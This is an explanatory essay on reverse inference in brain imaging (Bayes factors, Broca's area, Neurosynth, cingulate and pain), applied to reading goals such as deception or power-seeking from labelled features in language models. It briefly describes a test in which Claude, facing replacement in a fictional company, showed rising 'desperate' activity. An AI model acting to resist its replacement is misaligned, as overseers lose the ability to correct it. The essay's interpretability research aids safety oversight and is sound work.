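# Reverse inference: what neuroscience teaches about reading a network's goals from its internal activity

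## The inference from an active part to a function or a goal

Reverse inference is reasoning from brain activity back to the mental process or state that produced it. Most brain experiments use forward inference, from a known state to its activity. For example, a researcher who wants to study anxiety makes volunteers anxious and records what changes in their brains. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) describes the reverse, in which the researcher sees the same activity in somebody else and concludes that this person is anxious. That conclusion is safe only if nothing but anxiety produces the activity.

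AI researchers now reason in a similar way about language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can find patterns of internal activity that go with topics such as deception or power-seeking, and when such a pattern appears while a model is working, they may be tempted to infer that the model has a matching goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has experimented with using such patterns as tools in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

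Written out, a typical inference about a brain goes like this:

1. In studies where researchers cause volunteers pain, the anterior cingulate cortex (a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes) becomes active.
2. This person's anterior cingulate cortex is active now.
3. Therefore this person is in pain.

And one about a language model:

1. A certain pattern becomes active when the model processes text about deception, so researchers label it "deception".
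2. The pattern is active now, while the model answers a user.
3. Therefore the model is trying to deceive the user.

Neither conclusion follows from its premises. *Appendix G* of the imaging tutorial Andy's Brain Book points out that the anterior cingulate, together with a region called the insula, also becomes active during surprise, during effortful self-control and whenever something stands out. The premises do give some support, but how much depends on how often the same activity occurs without the pain or the deception.

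The argument about the model has a further flaw that the argument about the brain lacks. The volunteers in the pain studies were in pain, but the label "deception" came from texts that contained deception, and a model may process such a text without deceiving anyone. The argument therefore starts with a premise about the topic of the texts and draws a conclusion about the model's aim.

### What a scanner and an electrode measure

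Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the source of most pictures of "lit-up" brains, measures changes in blood oxygen. Active nerve cells use more oxygen, but local blood flow then rises by more than they need, so the tissue ends up with less oxygen-poor blood than before. The scanner detects the resulting magnetic change. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports that when volunteers did mental arithmetic, blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1% in the regions where the signal increased.

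The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records one signal for each. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) put a typical voxel at 55 cubic millimetres, which at ordinary cell densities contains a million neurons or more. The signal means little on its own, so researchers compare it between conditions. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) describes a simple design in which a volunteer lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and lies still again, and the researchers compare the signal during the task with the signal at rest. An "active" region is one with a higher signal during the task, so a different comparison can give a different map. This subtraction also assumes that one can add a mental process to a task without changing the rest of it, which Logothetis considers often untenable.

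Studies of the visual region V5 show how easily the signal can be misread. V5 responds to moving images. After people stare for a while at something moving one way, a still picture seems to drift the other way, and researchers found that the V5 signal was higher during this illusion. They attributed the rise to the firing of cells tuned to a direction of motion, and electrode studies in monkeys gave them good reason to do so. But the illusion also attracts attention, which strongly affects the signal. When later experimenters gave volunteers a second visual task to keep attention equal, they found no difference in the signal with and without the illusion.

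Even the direction of a signal change can mislead. Epp and colleagues found that oxygen use had moved in the opposite direction in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. When they averaged over larger areas, oxygen use did rise where the signal rose, but it did not reliably fall where the signal fell.

Single-cell recording is a much more direct measurement. A researcher lowers a microelectrode into the tissue beside one neuron and counts its spikes, the brief electrical pulses it uses to signal other cells. But the method's coverage is limited. Logothetis notes that electrodes favour large and very active cells, and many neurons may hardly spike at all. The two methods can also disagree. In some monkey experiments, the imaging signal stayed strong in places where spiking had stopped, apparently because it follows a region's input and internal processing more closely than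 its output. A region can therefore look active on a scan while sending very little to the rest of the brain.

### Units, features, labels and probes

A language model's activity is easy to measure, since anyone with access to the model's internals can read every number. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). The numbers inside the model are called its activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity and describes them as just as hard to understand.

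A unit, or artificial neuron, is one position in one of these lists. Units would be the natural counterpart of brain cells, but many researchers suspect that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own unit. When researchers treat such a direction as representing one concept, they call it a feature.

To find features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. If $x$ is the activity at one token, the SAE produces an approximation

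$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(x)$, which is never negative, is how strongly the feature is active. The SAE computes each $f_i(x)$ as a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training adjusts all of this to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

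The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the dictionary, which pushes most features to exactly zero on any given token. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the second term is weighted against the first.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such dictionaries on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% outside the dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that a different SAE can divide the same activity into different features. Whether a "deception feature" is active therefore depends partly on the dictionary, much as whether a brain region counts as active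 depends partly on the comparison task.

Training produces numbered features without names, so a person or another language model labels each feature with a short description after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, nearly all of those inputs mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, and the feature responded more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A label is a hypothesis about the feature and can be wrong.

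A probe starts with a variable the researcher picks in advance, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher collects activations from many examples where the answer is known and trains a simple classifier to predict it from those activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information can be extracted from the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. *From Correlation to Cause* warns that probes can pick up correlations that the network does not use.

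### Five claims about one active part

People slide from "the deception feature is active" to "the model wants to deceive" partly because words like "encodes" and "tracks" fit several different claims. Writing X for the content in question, there are at least five:

1. Information about X is present in the system.
2. The system represents X.
3. The system uses that representation.
4. The part has the function of doing X.
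5. The system pursues X as a goal.

A detective on a burglary squad thinks about theft all day but steals nothing. She walks more in months with many burglaries, so her shoes wear out faster, and a colleague could estimate the burglary rate by measuring the soles. The soles contain information about theft in the same sense in which a probe finds information in a network, but nobody would say that the soles are about theft.

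The map on her wall, with a pin for each break-in, is about theft. One sign of the difference is that the map can be wrong, because a pin can be in a street where nothing happened. Philosophers agree that a representation must allow for this sort of error, according to *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023). But the paper's survey of 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers found that respondents were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and were more willing to describe brain activity in causal terms such as "responds to". Claim 2 is therefore the least clear of the five, and arguments that rely on the word "represents" need extra scrutiny.

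A map of burglaries represents them just as well in an unused drawer as on a detective's wall. The detective uses her map if moving a pin would send a patrol to a different street. Hu and colleagues draw the same distinction between representing and using information in both brains and networks. For example, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object.

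Even if the squad relies on the map for everything it does, the map's function is still to help catch thieves. Favela and Machery distinguish two senses of "function". A part's function can be what it contributes causally to the larger system, or what it does that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why the heart exists. In either sense, a part that represents theft and is in use all day can have the function of opposing theft. Likewise, a model could be using a deception feature to spot a scam in a user's inbox. If disabling the feature spoiled the model's answer, that would show that the feature matters, but not what it was doing.

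As for claim 5, the detective does not aim to steal. A burglar in the same town has many of the same thoughts about which locks are weak and which houses are empty, so someone who could read only the topics of those thoughts would struggle to tell the two apart. Studying the map more closely would not help, since the burglar could use a copy of it.

Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own deception and power-seeking features, distinguishing knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. In a test described in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company. An activity pattern for "desperate" rose while Claude read an executive's pleading emails, and rose again while it composed its own response under threat of replacement. The activity alone does not show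 whose desperation the pattern concerned.

The five claims are best treated as a list of what an argument that starts from an active feature must still show before it reaches a goal. Each claim does not logically require the one before it, since a heart has a function but represents nothing. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) uses three broader categories: correlation with a content, a characteristic effect on behaviour, and a purpose that the behaviour serves. Strongly worded claims can still have good evidence behind them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a paper whose phrase "fully reverse-engineering" went beyond what its experiments had strictly shown, but whose findings several other groups then replicated.

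### What counts as pursuing a goal

Goal pursuit means selecting actions because they bring about an outcome. This working definition comes from research on animal learning, where Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds to changes both in its causal link to its consequences and in the value of those consequences.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive and then gives the rat the lever again, this time delivering nothing, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing earns the unattractive food. A rat that was pressing to get the food now presses less. After very long training, rats tend to keep pressing anyway, which researchers usually call a habit. Before the test, the two rats' behavior looked the same. Balleine and Dezfouli caution that continued pressing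 is ambiguous, because a confused or forgetful animal will also keep pressing.

Both halves of the definition matter, as the detective shows. If a collector moves some jewels to another house, the burglar changes his route, but the detective may change hers too, because she expects him there. They behave differently when the value changes. If both learn that the jewels are glass, the burglar stays at home, but the detective still keeps watch for him because an arrest is worth as much to her as before. For a language model that supposedly aims to leave a user with a false belief, the definition predicts, rather oddly, that the model should switch to writing the truth if the user were certain to disbelieve whatever it wrote.

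Other definitions start from the system's internal states. Psychologists have defined goals as internal representations of desired states, a definition that *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, quotes and finds heavier than necessary. The difficulty in applying it is showing that the represented state is desired, so the step from an active feature to a goal is longer than it looks. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) requires an internal state that forms before the action, that the system can carry out by different means in different settings, and that lasts while the action is under way. The second requirement resembles sensitivity to the route. None of the three concerns value, so a model that has merely taken in the next instruction on a list, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, can satisfy them all. This is a reasonable notion of an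 intention to do the next thing, but a worry about deception or power-seeking is also a worry that the model would look for another way if the first were blocked.

Researchers can record a part's activity during known tasks or inputs. They can also remove the part, by a lesion in a brain or by ablation in a network, which means switching the part off or replacing its activity. Or they can drive the part, with electric current in a brain or by steering in a model, which means adding to or subtracting from the model's activity along a chosen direction. A known-answer test checks these methods by applying them to a system whose workings are already known and seeing whether they recover those workings.

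## Reverse inference as logic and as probability

The inference from an active cingulate to pain follows a very common pattern. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of it in papers on brain imaging, the psychologist's own included. The pattern has three steps:

1. In this study, brain region Z was active while people did task A.
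2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were using mental process X.
3. Therefore people use process X when they do task A.

In one study that Poldrack cites, volunteers played an economic game in which they could punish partners who had cheated. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that earlier work had tied to reward. The researchers concluded that people find such punishment rewarding. Another group scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum while pups were suckling than after doses of cocaine. They concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine, although rats cannot report what they find rewarding, so the conclusion cannot be checked that way.

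These arguments have the form "if people are using process X, region Z is active; region Z is active; therefore people are using process X", which logicians call affirming the consequent. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it rained, because a sprinkler could also have wet it. The argument would be valid if region Z were active when, and only when, people were using process X. Poldrack and Wagner (2004), in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, doubted that many researchers would claim this even for the frontal regions whose functions they thought they understood.

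Scientists nevertheless reason this way routinely, and often with good results. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called it abduction. If a hypothesis would explain a surprising fact, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, fossil fish found far inland suggest that the sea once covered the land. Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak use of reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong use, which accepts the hypothesis as the best explanation available. The weak use needs little defence, since the next experiment can correct a bad guess. The strong use requires showing how much the activity supports the conclusion, and Poldrack used probability to do this.

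### From activity to a probability

Let COG be the event that people are using the process in question, and ACT the event that the region is active. There are two ways to write the probability that both happen (a vertical bar means "given"):

$$P(ACT \mid COG)\,P(COG) = P(COG \mid ACT)\,P(ACT)$$

Dividing both sides by $P(ACT)$ gives Bayes' theorem. Since the region can be active either with the process or without it, $P(ACT)$ is the sum of two parts, and the result is

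$$P(COG \mid ACT) = \frac{P(ACT \mid COG)\,P(COG)}{P(ACT \mid COG)\,P(COG) + P(ACT \mid \neg COG)\,P(\neg COG)}$$

The terms are:

- $P(COG)$, the prior, is the probability that people are using the process before anyone looks at the scan. It depends on the task, so Poldrack notes that one should strictly write $P(COG \mid TASK)$.
- $P(\neg COG)$ is the probability that they are not using it, or $1 - P(COG)$.
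- $P(ACT \mid COG)$ is how often the region is active when people use the process. Ordinary experiments, which go from a known process to its activity, estimate this number.
- $P(ACT \mid \neg COG)$ is how often the region is active when they do not.
- $P(COG \mid ACT)$, the posterior, is the probability that they are using the process, given the activity.

Poldrack illustrates the theorem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sky is cloudy on 30% of days, and it never rains without clouds. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 0.2 × 1 / 0.3, or about 0.67, even though the probability of clouds on a rainy day is 1.

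The role of each part is easier to see in odds, which are the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. If one writes out the theorem for COG and for not-COG and divides the first by the second, $P(ACT)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(COG \mid ACT)}{P(\neg COG \mid ACT)} = \frac{P(ACT \mid COG)}{P(ACT \mid \neg COG)} \times \frac{P(COG)}{P(\neg COG)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures selectivity. The scan affects the calculation only through this factor, as would a labelled feature in a language model. A region that responds reliably to a process can still have a Bayes factor of 1. Calzavarini and Cevolani quote an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni, in which difficult memory tasks activate part of the frontal cortex 80% of the time, but so do pain, recognising emotions and much else. Activity there would not be evidence of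 a memory task.

### The case of Broca's area

To see how selective a real region is, Poldrack took Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that researchers have long associated with language. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, each with a code for the kind of mental process it concerned. Poldrack placed an imaginary cube, 20 mm wide, around a point in this area and counted the comparisons that had reported activity inside it:

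| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Dividing 19.1 by 8.5 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is

$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.5}{0.191 \times 0.5 + 0.085 \times 0.5} \approx 0.69$$

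By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Activity in one of the brain's best-known language regions falls in the weak range as evidence that a person is using language.

A prior of 0.5 is also generous. As Poldrack points out, researchers mostly use reverse inference when the task was not designed to involve the process, and then the prior is lower. With a prior of 0.1, the same activity gives

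$$\frac{0.191 \times 0.1}{0.191 \times 0.1 + 0.085 \times 0.9} \approx 0.20$$

The activity has doubled the probability of language, and the odds are still four to one against it.

Although the posterior is 0.69, more of the comparisons in the table that activated the region were about something else (199) than about language (166), because the database held many more comparisons of other kinds. The region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others, so finding it inactive is only weak evidence against language, lowering a prior of 0.5 to about 0.47.

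These figures are rough. Researchers choose which experiments to run and publish, and Poldrack says it is an open question how this affects selectivity estimates. A comparison between two language tasks may also subtract the activity they share, which would make the region look less responsive than it is. Later researchers built much larger databases, which led to a dispute over whether the cingulate is selective for pain after all.

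The Bayes factor also depends on the size of the cube. Poldrack repeated the count with four sizes and got a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. From a prior of 0.5, the smallest cube gives a posterior of 0.82 and the largest 0.63. A bigger cube includes neighbouring tissue that does other things, so the percentage of non-language comparisons with activity in the cube rises proportionally faster than the percentage of language comparisons. If the cube held the whole brain, every comparison with any activity would count, and the Bayes factor would be close to 1.

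Estimates for small regions are less certain because fewer comparisons fall inside them. But the regions that researchers name in practice are big. One standard atlas gives the part of the frontal lobe that people often equate with Broca's area a volume of about 20,000 cubic millimetres, roughly that of a cube 27 mm wide. Averaging scans from people whose brains differ in layout also blurs neighbouring areas together. Fedorenko and colleagues (2013) warned that most earlier evidence for all-purpose regions in the human brain came from methods that overestimate how much the activity of different tasks overlaps. Some of the apparent lack of selectivity may therefore come from the methods.

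In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf (2021) distinguishes predictive reverse inference, in which the activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, from functional reverse inference, in which the activity also carries out the process. Even a very large Bayes factor, if it comes from counts like BrainMap's, can support only the predictive kind. Doctors use the level of a form of haemoglobin in the blood as a sign of diabetes without supposing that it causes the disease. Similarly, Weiskopf argues in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* that a brain signature of deception could be accurate enough for a court without being the activity that implements the intention to deceive.

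### Selectivity within a single task

Poldrack's calculation compares language with everything else in the database, including experiments on pain, movement and music. Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed judging selectivity within the task at hand instead. The Bayes factor becomes

$$\frac{P(ACT \mid COG, TASK)}{P(ACT \mid \neg COG, TASK)}$$

For example, suppose volunteers read single words, and a region is active in 60% of comparisons where they silently sound out the words and in 6% of comparisons where they don't. The Bayes factor is 10, which raises a prior of 0.5 to a posterior of 0.91. It doesn't matter that the region also responds to pain if nobody in the experiment is in pain. But if the two figures were 60% and 50%, the Bayes factor would be only 1.2, even if the region seemed very selective in the database as a whole.

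Poldrack and Wagner had given a real example of the favourable case. Many experiments suggested that the front of the left inferior prefrontal cortex, the region that contains Broca's area, responds more when people process the meaning of words, and the rear more when they process their sound. For instance, the front was more active when volunteers decided whether words named living things than when they counted syllables, and the rear showed the opposite.

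Psychologists had argued for thirty years about whether repeating words to oneself, without thinking about their meaning, is enough to form a lasting memory. Researchers scanned people as they repeated words this way and found that they later had better memory for words that had produced more activity in the rear part. Poldrack and Wagner inferred that processing the sounds of words helps form memories.

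This inference is fairly strong. People who silently repeat words are almost certainly processing sounds, so the prior was high, and the scan mainly linked the amount of this processing to later memory. Two findings still leave room for doubt. The rear part also responds during some tasks about meaning. Another group found the front part active when people judged the vowels in made-up words, although less than half as active as when they judged the meanings of real words.

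Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis and objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which peer reviewers had started to use. But Poldrack replied that researchers almost never make the inference within a well-studied task, and that they make it when an unexpected region is active in a task that nobody fully understands, as the striatum was in the punishment game.

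Both sides are right. Calculating Hutzler's number requires earlier experiments with nearly the same task, in which researchers knew by other means whether people were using the process. The inference can be strong when many such experiments exist, but then there is often less left to find out.

### Comparing rival hypotheses

The prior is the least objective part of the calculation, and the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed doing without it. In Calzavarini and Cevolani's summary of this view, researchers should compare how probable the observed activity is under each rival hypothesis and ignore how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand. If the activity has a probability of 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.2 under its rival, it favours the first by four to one.

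Naming one rival also means we only have to estimate the probability of the activity given that rival. Otherwise we need $P(ACT \mid \neg COG)$, which averages over everything else people might be doing and so depends on how common each of those things is.

A likelihood ratio alone does not establish how probable a hypothesis is. Titelbaum (2024) gives the example of a medical test that multiplies the odds of a disease by nine. A doctor who began at 50% should end at 90%, but one who began at one in a thousand should still put the disease below 1%. Likewise, a scan that favours pain over surprise by nine to one does not by itself show that the person is probably in pain. The favoured hypothesis can also be a bad one if nobody thought of the right explanation.

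Brain scans of people considering trolley problems are a good test of the comparative approach. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you switch it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large person off a footbridge into its path. Most people would use the switch but not push. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, compare two explanations, one in which people follow an abstract rule against using a person as a means, and one in which the thought of pushing somebody produces a negative emotion that blocks the calculation of lives saved. Joshua Greene's group found more activity in regions associated with emotion for problems like the footbridge, and more in regions associated with working memory and control for problems like the switch. Del Pinal and Nathan conclude that the scans favour the emotional explanation.

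How much the scans favour the theory depends on what else activates those regions. Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, points out that moral decisions consistently activate a set of regions that people also use to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Someone who reasons purely by rules may also do this when asked to picture pushing a stranger off a bridge. Both explanations would then predict much of the activity, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Klein elsewhere called the scans "an extremely weak test" of the theory, and *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a recent critique of the same research, repeats that verdict.

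Greene's group also had evidence from behaviour. People who approved of personal harm, such as pushing somebody, took longer to answer than people who rejected it, while the pattern was reversed for impersonal harm. The group read the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack thinks such evidence can strengthen a reverse inference by raising the prior, but notes that inferring a mental process from behaviour has the same form and the same limits. An unfamiliar question or a long calculation can also slow an answer, so the strength of a delay as evidence depends on its Bayes factor too. Anyone who rejects reverse inference from brain scans on logical grounds alone would also have to reject much of experimental psychology.

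Levin and a co-author go further and argue that reverse inference can never exceed the limits of behavioural methods. Their argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than by the tissue that does it. Even if they are right, a scan can be useful where behavioural evidence is hard to get.

Besides the scans, Del Pinal and Nathan cite studies that better support the emotional explanation. People were more willing to push after researchers had put them in a good mood, and so were patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotions. In these studies, judgements differed along with emotional responses, so nobody had to infer an emotion from an active brain region.

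*Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) offers a way to compare theories without knowing what any region does. It uses "forward inference" in a narrower sense than usual. If one theory holds that two conditions involve the same processes and a second holds that they involve different ones, a qualitative difference in brain activity between the conditions supports the second theory. The method assumes only that a process does not move from one region to another within the experiment.

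The example concerns recognition memory. People sometimes remember the occasion on which they saw a word, and sometimes just know that they have seen it. Some psychologists think these are two kinds of memory, while others think they differ only in strength. Henson's group found that a region in the posterior cingulate, near the back of the brain, was more active when people remembered, and a region in the right frontal lobe was more active when they just knew. If the two differed only in strength, activity should not rise in one region and fall in the other.

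Henson sets strict criteria for calling such a difference qualitative. The gap in activity between two experimental conditions must differ reliably between the two regions. It isn't enough for one region to pass a statistical threshold in one condition and the second region to pass it in the other, because a region may miss the threshold through noise. Both regions must also change in the same direction, relative to a baseline, in at least one condition. Otherwise a single process might excite one region and suppress the other. Few studies at the time had reported tests that met these criteria.

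The memory experiment met these requirements but did not settle the question. Henson's group suspected that the frontal region helped double-check uncertain answers, so they ran a second experiment in which people rated their confidence. The region was most active when confidence was low, whether people judged a word to be old or new. A theory with one kind of memory plus a checking process could therefore explain the results. Henson acknowledges that the method is limited because a third theory can always reinterpret a difference between two conditions, although that theory must make predictions of its own.

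*Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* adds that the method is lopsided, since many findings could support a two-process theory, while a one-process theory has to rely on finding no difference. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* warns of the "consistency fallacy" of treating results that merely fit a theory as evidence for it. In terms of probability, a result that a theory and its rival predict equally well has a Bayes factor of 1.

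### When the category is wrong

None of these calculations tests whether the mental processes are named correctly. Suppose that Broca's area puts things in order, whether they are words, notes or movements, and has no role specific to language. Suppose also that it is active in 30% of comparisons that require a lot of ordering and in 3% of the rest, and that 60% of language comparisons require a lot of ordering but only 20% of others do. The region would then be active in 19.2% of language comparisons and 8.4% of others, almost exactly what Poldrack found.

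In this invented example, the Bayes factor for ordering is 10, while language has no effect of its own. A researcher who saw the region respond to a melody would infer language and be wrong. Ten times as many scans would make the figure of 2.3 more precise but would not correct the mistake, because the database has no code for ordering.

A cognitive ontology is the set of mental categories that researchers work with. Poldrack thought the most important limitation of the Broca's area analysis was that BrainMap's ontology was coarse. BrainMap's headings for cognition included attention, language, memory, music, reasoning, space and time, with a few subdivisions such as syntax and working memory. There is little reason to expect the brain to divide its work into these categories. "Reward" has the same problem in the studies of punishment and suckling, since a region that responded to anything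 important or unexpected would also respond to many rewards.

One remedy is to describe a region's function more generally. A region at the back of the left temporal lobe is more active when people see words than when they see checkerboards, and some researchers named it the visual word form area. But it also responds when people name pictures or colours and when they read Braille by touch. Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that its real function is "sensorimotor integration", which fits all these tasks. If a description covers every case in which the region is active, the reverse inference is certain to be correct.

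Klein objects that it is also almost uninformative. The pistons in a truck with an engine brake usually drive the wheels, but when the brake is on they compress air and slow the truck. A description that covers both, such as "controls the truck's speed", applies to almost everything under the bonnet. Similarly, nearly all of the cortex integrates sensation and movement at some level of abstraction, so learning that a region does this rules out hardly any theories.

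Klein prefers to let a region's function depend on its context:

1. In context C, the function of region R is F.
2. R is active in context C′.
3. C′ is a case of C.
4. Therefore the function of R in C′ is F.

This argument is valid, unlike the one Poldrack criticised. The difficulty now is showing that the new context is a case of the old one. By context Klein means the network of regions that are working together, which experimenters usually guess from the task and can easily get wrong. When one group found that part of the temporal lobe responded more to faces than to houses, they took it as evidence for a specialised face module. Another group made the same comparison but saw one recognition process working on two kinds of object. The groups disagreed about whether looking at faces and looking at houses are different tasks, and they could not resolve this from the scans.

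Klein and, separately, Clark Glymour and Catherine Hanson have therefore suggested looking at whole networks instead of single regions. A combination of regions can be more selective than any one region. If two regions each had a Bayes factor of 2.3 and responded independently of each other, whether or not the process was present, activity in both would have a factor of about 5, and a third such region would raise it to about 12. But regions in a network tend to be active together. If two of them always were, the second would add nothing, so the combined factor has to be estimated from data rather than by multiplying the individual factors.

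Researchers can also use network patterns to test the categories themselves. Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues collected studies of four supposed components of mental control: choosing a response, holding one back, working memory, and switching between tasks. They trained a classifier to tell the components apart by their patterns of brain activity. It did well for most pairs, but had much more trouble distinguishing task switching from the others. This suggests that "task switching" may not name a distinct process, although it had seemed a reasonable category to the psychologists who designed the experiments.

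Replacing it with something better is harder. One could derive the categories statistically, by looking for patterns of activity that recur across many tasks. McCaffrey and Machery (2016), in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*, object that building an ontology this way risks treating a mathematical pattern as a real mental process. Someone would still have to name each pattern, presumably by looking at the tasks in which it was strong.

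A wrong category causes errors in forward inference, before anyone reasons backwards. Klein thinks the usual name, "the problem of reverse inference", wrongly suggests that ordinary forward inference is sound. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues similarly, in a talk described in the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology* (2025), that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and too easy on forward inference. For example, researchers used forward inference when they compared words with checkerboards and named the visual word form area. If that name is wrong, everyone who later infers reading from activity there repeats their mistake.

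## Evidence from thousands of scans: databases and decoders

People coded the database behind Poldrack's figures for Broca's area by hand, one comparison at a time. In *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011), Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues replaced this hand coding with a program called Neurosynth. It counts how often each word appears in an imaging paper and copies the coordinates of reported brain activity from the paper's tables. The first version covered 3,489 papers and 100,953 points of activity.

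The rules are crude. A paper counts as being about pain if at least one word in every thousand is "pain", and a voxel counts as active if it lies within 10 mm of a listed point. The program doesn't distinguish between the different comparisons in a paper, or between increases and decreases in activity. These shortcuts matter less than one might expect. Yarkoni and colleagues went through 265 of the pain papers by hand and ran a conventional analysis on the 66 that properly compared painful stimulation with a baseline. Their map correlated at 0.84 with the automatic one.

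### Forward and reverse maps

For each word and each voxel, Neurosynth sorts the papers into a four-cell table like the one for Broca's area. T means that a paper uses the word, and A means that the paper reports activity at the voxel. The forward map shows $P(A \mid T)$ at every voxel, and the reverse map shows $P(T \mid A)$.

The reverse map needs a prior. Some words are far more common than others, so Yarkoni and colleagues gave every word a prior of 0.5 to put them on a level footing. Bayes' theorem then shrinks to

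$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid T) + P(A \mid \neg T)} = \frac{B}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the Bayes factor. A value of 0.5 means that the activity is no evidence either way. To keep rare words from producing extreme values, the program adds two imaginary papers to each count, one with activity and one without. If $k$ of the $n$ papers that use a word report activity at a voxel, it estimates $P(A \mid T)$ as $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A word that appears in a single paper, with activity, gets 2/3 instead of 1.

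The two kinds of map can look very different. For working memory, the strongest regions in the forward map included the side of the frontal lobe and the front of the insula, while the most selective regions in the reverse map were the very front of the frontal lobe and the rear of the parietal lobe. Activity in some frontal regions even made pain or emotion less likely to be the topic of a study, although studies of those topics consistently activated the regions. This happens when other studies activate the region more often. If a region is active in 20% of pain studies and 25% of the rest, the Bayes factor for pain is 0.8.

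### Is the cingulate selective for pain?

Inferring pain from activity in the cingulate seemed to be a standard example of a bad reverse inference, because so many other things activate the region. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth, which by then included 10,903 studies, to argue that the inference does work for the dorsal (upper) part.

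As usual, their forward maps showed activity in the region for pain, conflict, mental control and anything salient. Of the reverse maps, only those for pain words covered most of the region. They then chose eight evenly spaced points along the midline and compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience". "Pain" passed their significance threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and the other two at none. When they searched all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points. The top term was "chronic pain" at one of the remaining points and "clinically" at the other, where "pain" came second.

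Lieberman and Eisenberger also thought that researchers often confuse the dorsal cingulate with the supplementary motor area just above it, and gave the original Neurosynth paper as one example. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015) admitted this mistake but pointed out that Lieberman and Eisenberger had made it too. In 2003 they had reported that social exclusion activates the dorsal cingulate, and inferred that the pain of rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain. In Neurosynth, the spot they reported is most strongly associated with terms about movement, and is not significantly associated with "pain".

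Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, made the more basic objection that a z-score measures the amount of evidence for an association, not its strength. Suppose a voxel is active in 10% of the 10,000 studies that don't use a given word. If 400 studies use the word and the voxel is active in 20% of them, the Bayes factor is 2 and the z-score is about 6.4. If only 100 studies use the word and the voxel is active in 25% of them, the Bayes factor rises to 2.5 but the z-score falls to about 4.9. Researchers have studied pain a great deal, so any comparison of z-scores favors it.

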